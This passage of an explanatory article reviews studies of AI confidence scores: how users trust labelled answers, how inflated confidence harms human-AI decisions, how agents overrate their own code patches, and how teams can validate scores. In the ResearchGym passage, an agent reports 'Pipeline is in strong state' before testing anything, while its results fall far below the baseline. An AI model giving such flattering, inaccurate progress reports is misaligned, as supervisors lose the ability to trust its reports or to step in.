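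- a high or low confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage
- icons of sources
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. People who saw a confidence indicator rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, about the same gap. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Many of the ratings were no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

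People in the experiment who saw a low-confidence warning still rated the answer as closer to accurate than inaccurate, so the warning had little effect. Such a warning probably wouldn't prompt many checks. But the experiment measured only opinions, and participants had nothing to decide and no reason to look anything up.

Next, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The differences between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. We should expect this, because a confidence score is only evidence about whether an answer is right, and people no longer need that evidence once they know. A misleading score could still do harm, because chatbot users are seldom told whether an answer is right and may act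 on it before they find out.

Medical answers received lower ratings for accuracy and trust than answers on other topics. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had weaker effects on medical questions, but they found no statistically significant difference between topics in how much the confidence level changed perceived accuracy. Weaker effects would be unfortunate because 79% of the survey respondents considered it important to know when confidence in a medical answer is low.

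### What models know and what people think they know

Without a score, people have to judge an answer by its wording, and they do this badly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model. Participants read the model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

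The models' internal confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of .75 to .78, compared with .59 to .60 for people who read the ordinary explanations, so the explanations didn't convey useful information the models had about their own errors. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally believed the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. People were more confident in the answer when the phrase expressed more certainty, as intended. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was .54 with long explanations and .57 when the reply contained only the answer and the phrase. A user who asks for a score and a justification may therefore find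 the answer more convincing without being any better at judging whether it is right.

To estimate what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases where the two matched. People's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before.

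The likely reason is that participants had no better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could use only their own knowledge, and most weren't experts. A score that signals doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

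Checking doesn't always reveal an error. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no scores could search the web, but they correctly answered only about half of the questions the AI got wrong. In the example of 1,000 answers, if checks catch only half of the errors in the checked answers, 125 errors pass with informative scores and about 192 with collapsed ones. The benefit of informative scores is then half what it would be if checks caught every error.

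### When the displayed confidence is too high

The second premise is that wrong answers often get high scores. The social science labeling tests showed that this is true of some models and much less true of others. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that an average of 47% of the answers older models marked as confident were wrong. It also found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the model expressed certainty, so leaving out the score doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

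Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of inflated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by keeping an AI's accuracy fixed and changing only its displayed confidence. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group.

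| Average displayed confidence | Adopted the AI's suggestion | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 |

When the AI's stated confidence was inflated by ten points, people lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. They adopted more of its wrong suggestions, with the misuse rate rising from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of them realised that the AI was overconfident.

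In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. Among participants with the overconfident AI, 74% now recognised that it was overconfident, and the misuse rate fell to 32%. But they also rejected more good advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly better than the 7.2 without the warning. Telling people that a score is inflated may make them distrust the answers as well as the score.

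These experiments show that calibrated scores are better than inflated ones. They don't show that inflated scores are worse than no scores, because every group saw a score. Even the overconfident AI improved people's accuracy. The researchers measured whether people adopted advice, so the results don't show whether high confidence would discourage someone from looking up the answer.

Even without a score, a confident tone can mislead in a similar way. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff reviewed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

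But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases they answered inconsistently, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. As the report's title suggests, an answer could be wrong one day and right the next. Full Fact calls this a confidence problem, although it didn't collect confidence scores. A user who asks only once can't see the change, so a confident tone may hide that the chatbot would answer differently tomorrow.

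### When software acts on the score

Companies can also build stated scores into automated pipelines. A program might accept every answer scored at 0.8 or above and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Nobody then checks the high-scored answers, so the first premise is true by design. The reviewer in the example could stop at an answer that looked odd, but the program accepts any answer that meets the threshold.

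This is a particular problem for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents fix problems in real software projects. For each of 100 tasks, a second agent built on the same model inspected the proposed code change, or patch, and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
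|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | .58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | .55 |

These estimates were far too high and barely separated working patches from broken ones. On average across the models, about 72 of every 100 patches failed, and the reviewing agents gave 72% of the failures a score of at least 0.7. A pipeline that accepted every patch with such a score would let through about 52 broken patches per 100 tasks.

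Asking several models didn't provide an independent check. Before anyone had attempted the tasks, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of them. That shared prediction was right in only 13% of those cases, so a pipeline that accepted work whenever the three models agreed would have performed very badly.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the share of failures scored at 0.7 or above fell from 72% to 45%. That would reduce the number of broken patches let through from about 52 to 32 per 100 tasks, although the review cost about twice as much.

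For GPT, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the scores of working and broken patches by about the same amount. It didn't rank the patches any better, so a higher threshold could have achieved much the same result. Scores for Gemini and Claude fell more on broken patches, which suggests a real improvement, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. More capable models have since replaced all three, and the study can't show whether the newer ones rate their own work more accurately.

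Other studies of agents found the same overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 overestimated its success on all five benchmarks, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking for more elaborate reports of uncertainty may also have made agents perform slightly worse. Across five models, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.8% and 27.0% with the two more elaborate ones, though differences this small could be noise.

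Progress reports can be just as misleading. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that declared "Pipeline is in strong state". Its average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method it was supposed to beat. The agent tended to make such statements after changing its code or starting a job, before testing anything. A supervisor who read only these updates would have had no reason to step in.

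*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a score an agent gives partway through a task should estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed, not that the latest step is correct. Many different steps can lead to a solution, so it's often unclear whether a single step is right. Even when it is clear, high scores for single steps can be misleading. If a task has 20 steps, each independently has a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds only 36% of the time, but a pipeline that escalates work when a step scores below 0.8 would never escalate it.

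### Testing a score before relying on it

These results show the danger of using an untested score, but defenders of confidence scores can reply that a tested one may be very useful. In the photo experiment, people gained most from the AI when its confidence was calibrated. Stated scores also separated right answers from wrong ones well in some of the recent tests described earlier. In the example of 1,000 answers, good scores cut the errors that passed from 140 to 50 with no extra work.

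Zhang and colleagues recommend validating stated scores before using them to make any decision. If the scores barely vary or depend heavily on the prompt's wording, they shouldn't determine which answers a system withholds. If they vary and predict correctness on new examples, they can help rank answers, but a score of 80% still shouldn't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

To validate a score, someone first has to collect answers from the task where it will be used and mark each one right or wrong. Good results on trivia are weak evidence that the scores will be reliable for contracts or medical records. For agents, the mark has to be based on whether the finished work succeeded. The test should also use the same prompt that people will use in practice, because rewording the request can move many scores across a threshold.

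The precision of a team's estimate of how many errors a threshold catches depends more on the number of wrong answers in the sample than on the sample's total size. Suppose a team marks 200 answers and finds 40 errors, 30 of which have scores below the threshold. The threshold catches 75% of the errors in the sample, but the true figure could be from about 60% to 86%. If the model made mistakes 5% of the time, the team would need to mark about 800 answers for the same precision.

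The team should then count how often each score occurs. If 95% of the answers have one of two high scores, moving the threshold slightly could change the number of checks from a few dozen to nearly all the answers. The team can also use the marked answers to correct scores that are too high overall. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT with a standard mathematical adjustment, which reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But this kind of adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC would still be .58. The team could realistically estimate how many patches fail, but the scores still wouldn't show which ones to inspect.

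Finally, somebody needs to keep checking a random sample of high-scoring answers, because people who check only the low-scoring ones never learn how many errors they miss. In the example, 7% of the unflagged answers are wrong with informative scores and 19% with collapsed ones. A spot check of 50 would find three or four errors in the first case and about ten in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. Even if the check found no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 6%. The team should repeat these checks whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes, and at regular intervals, because chatbots' answers can change without notice.
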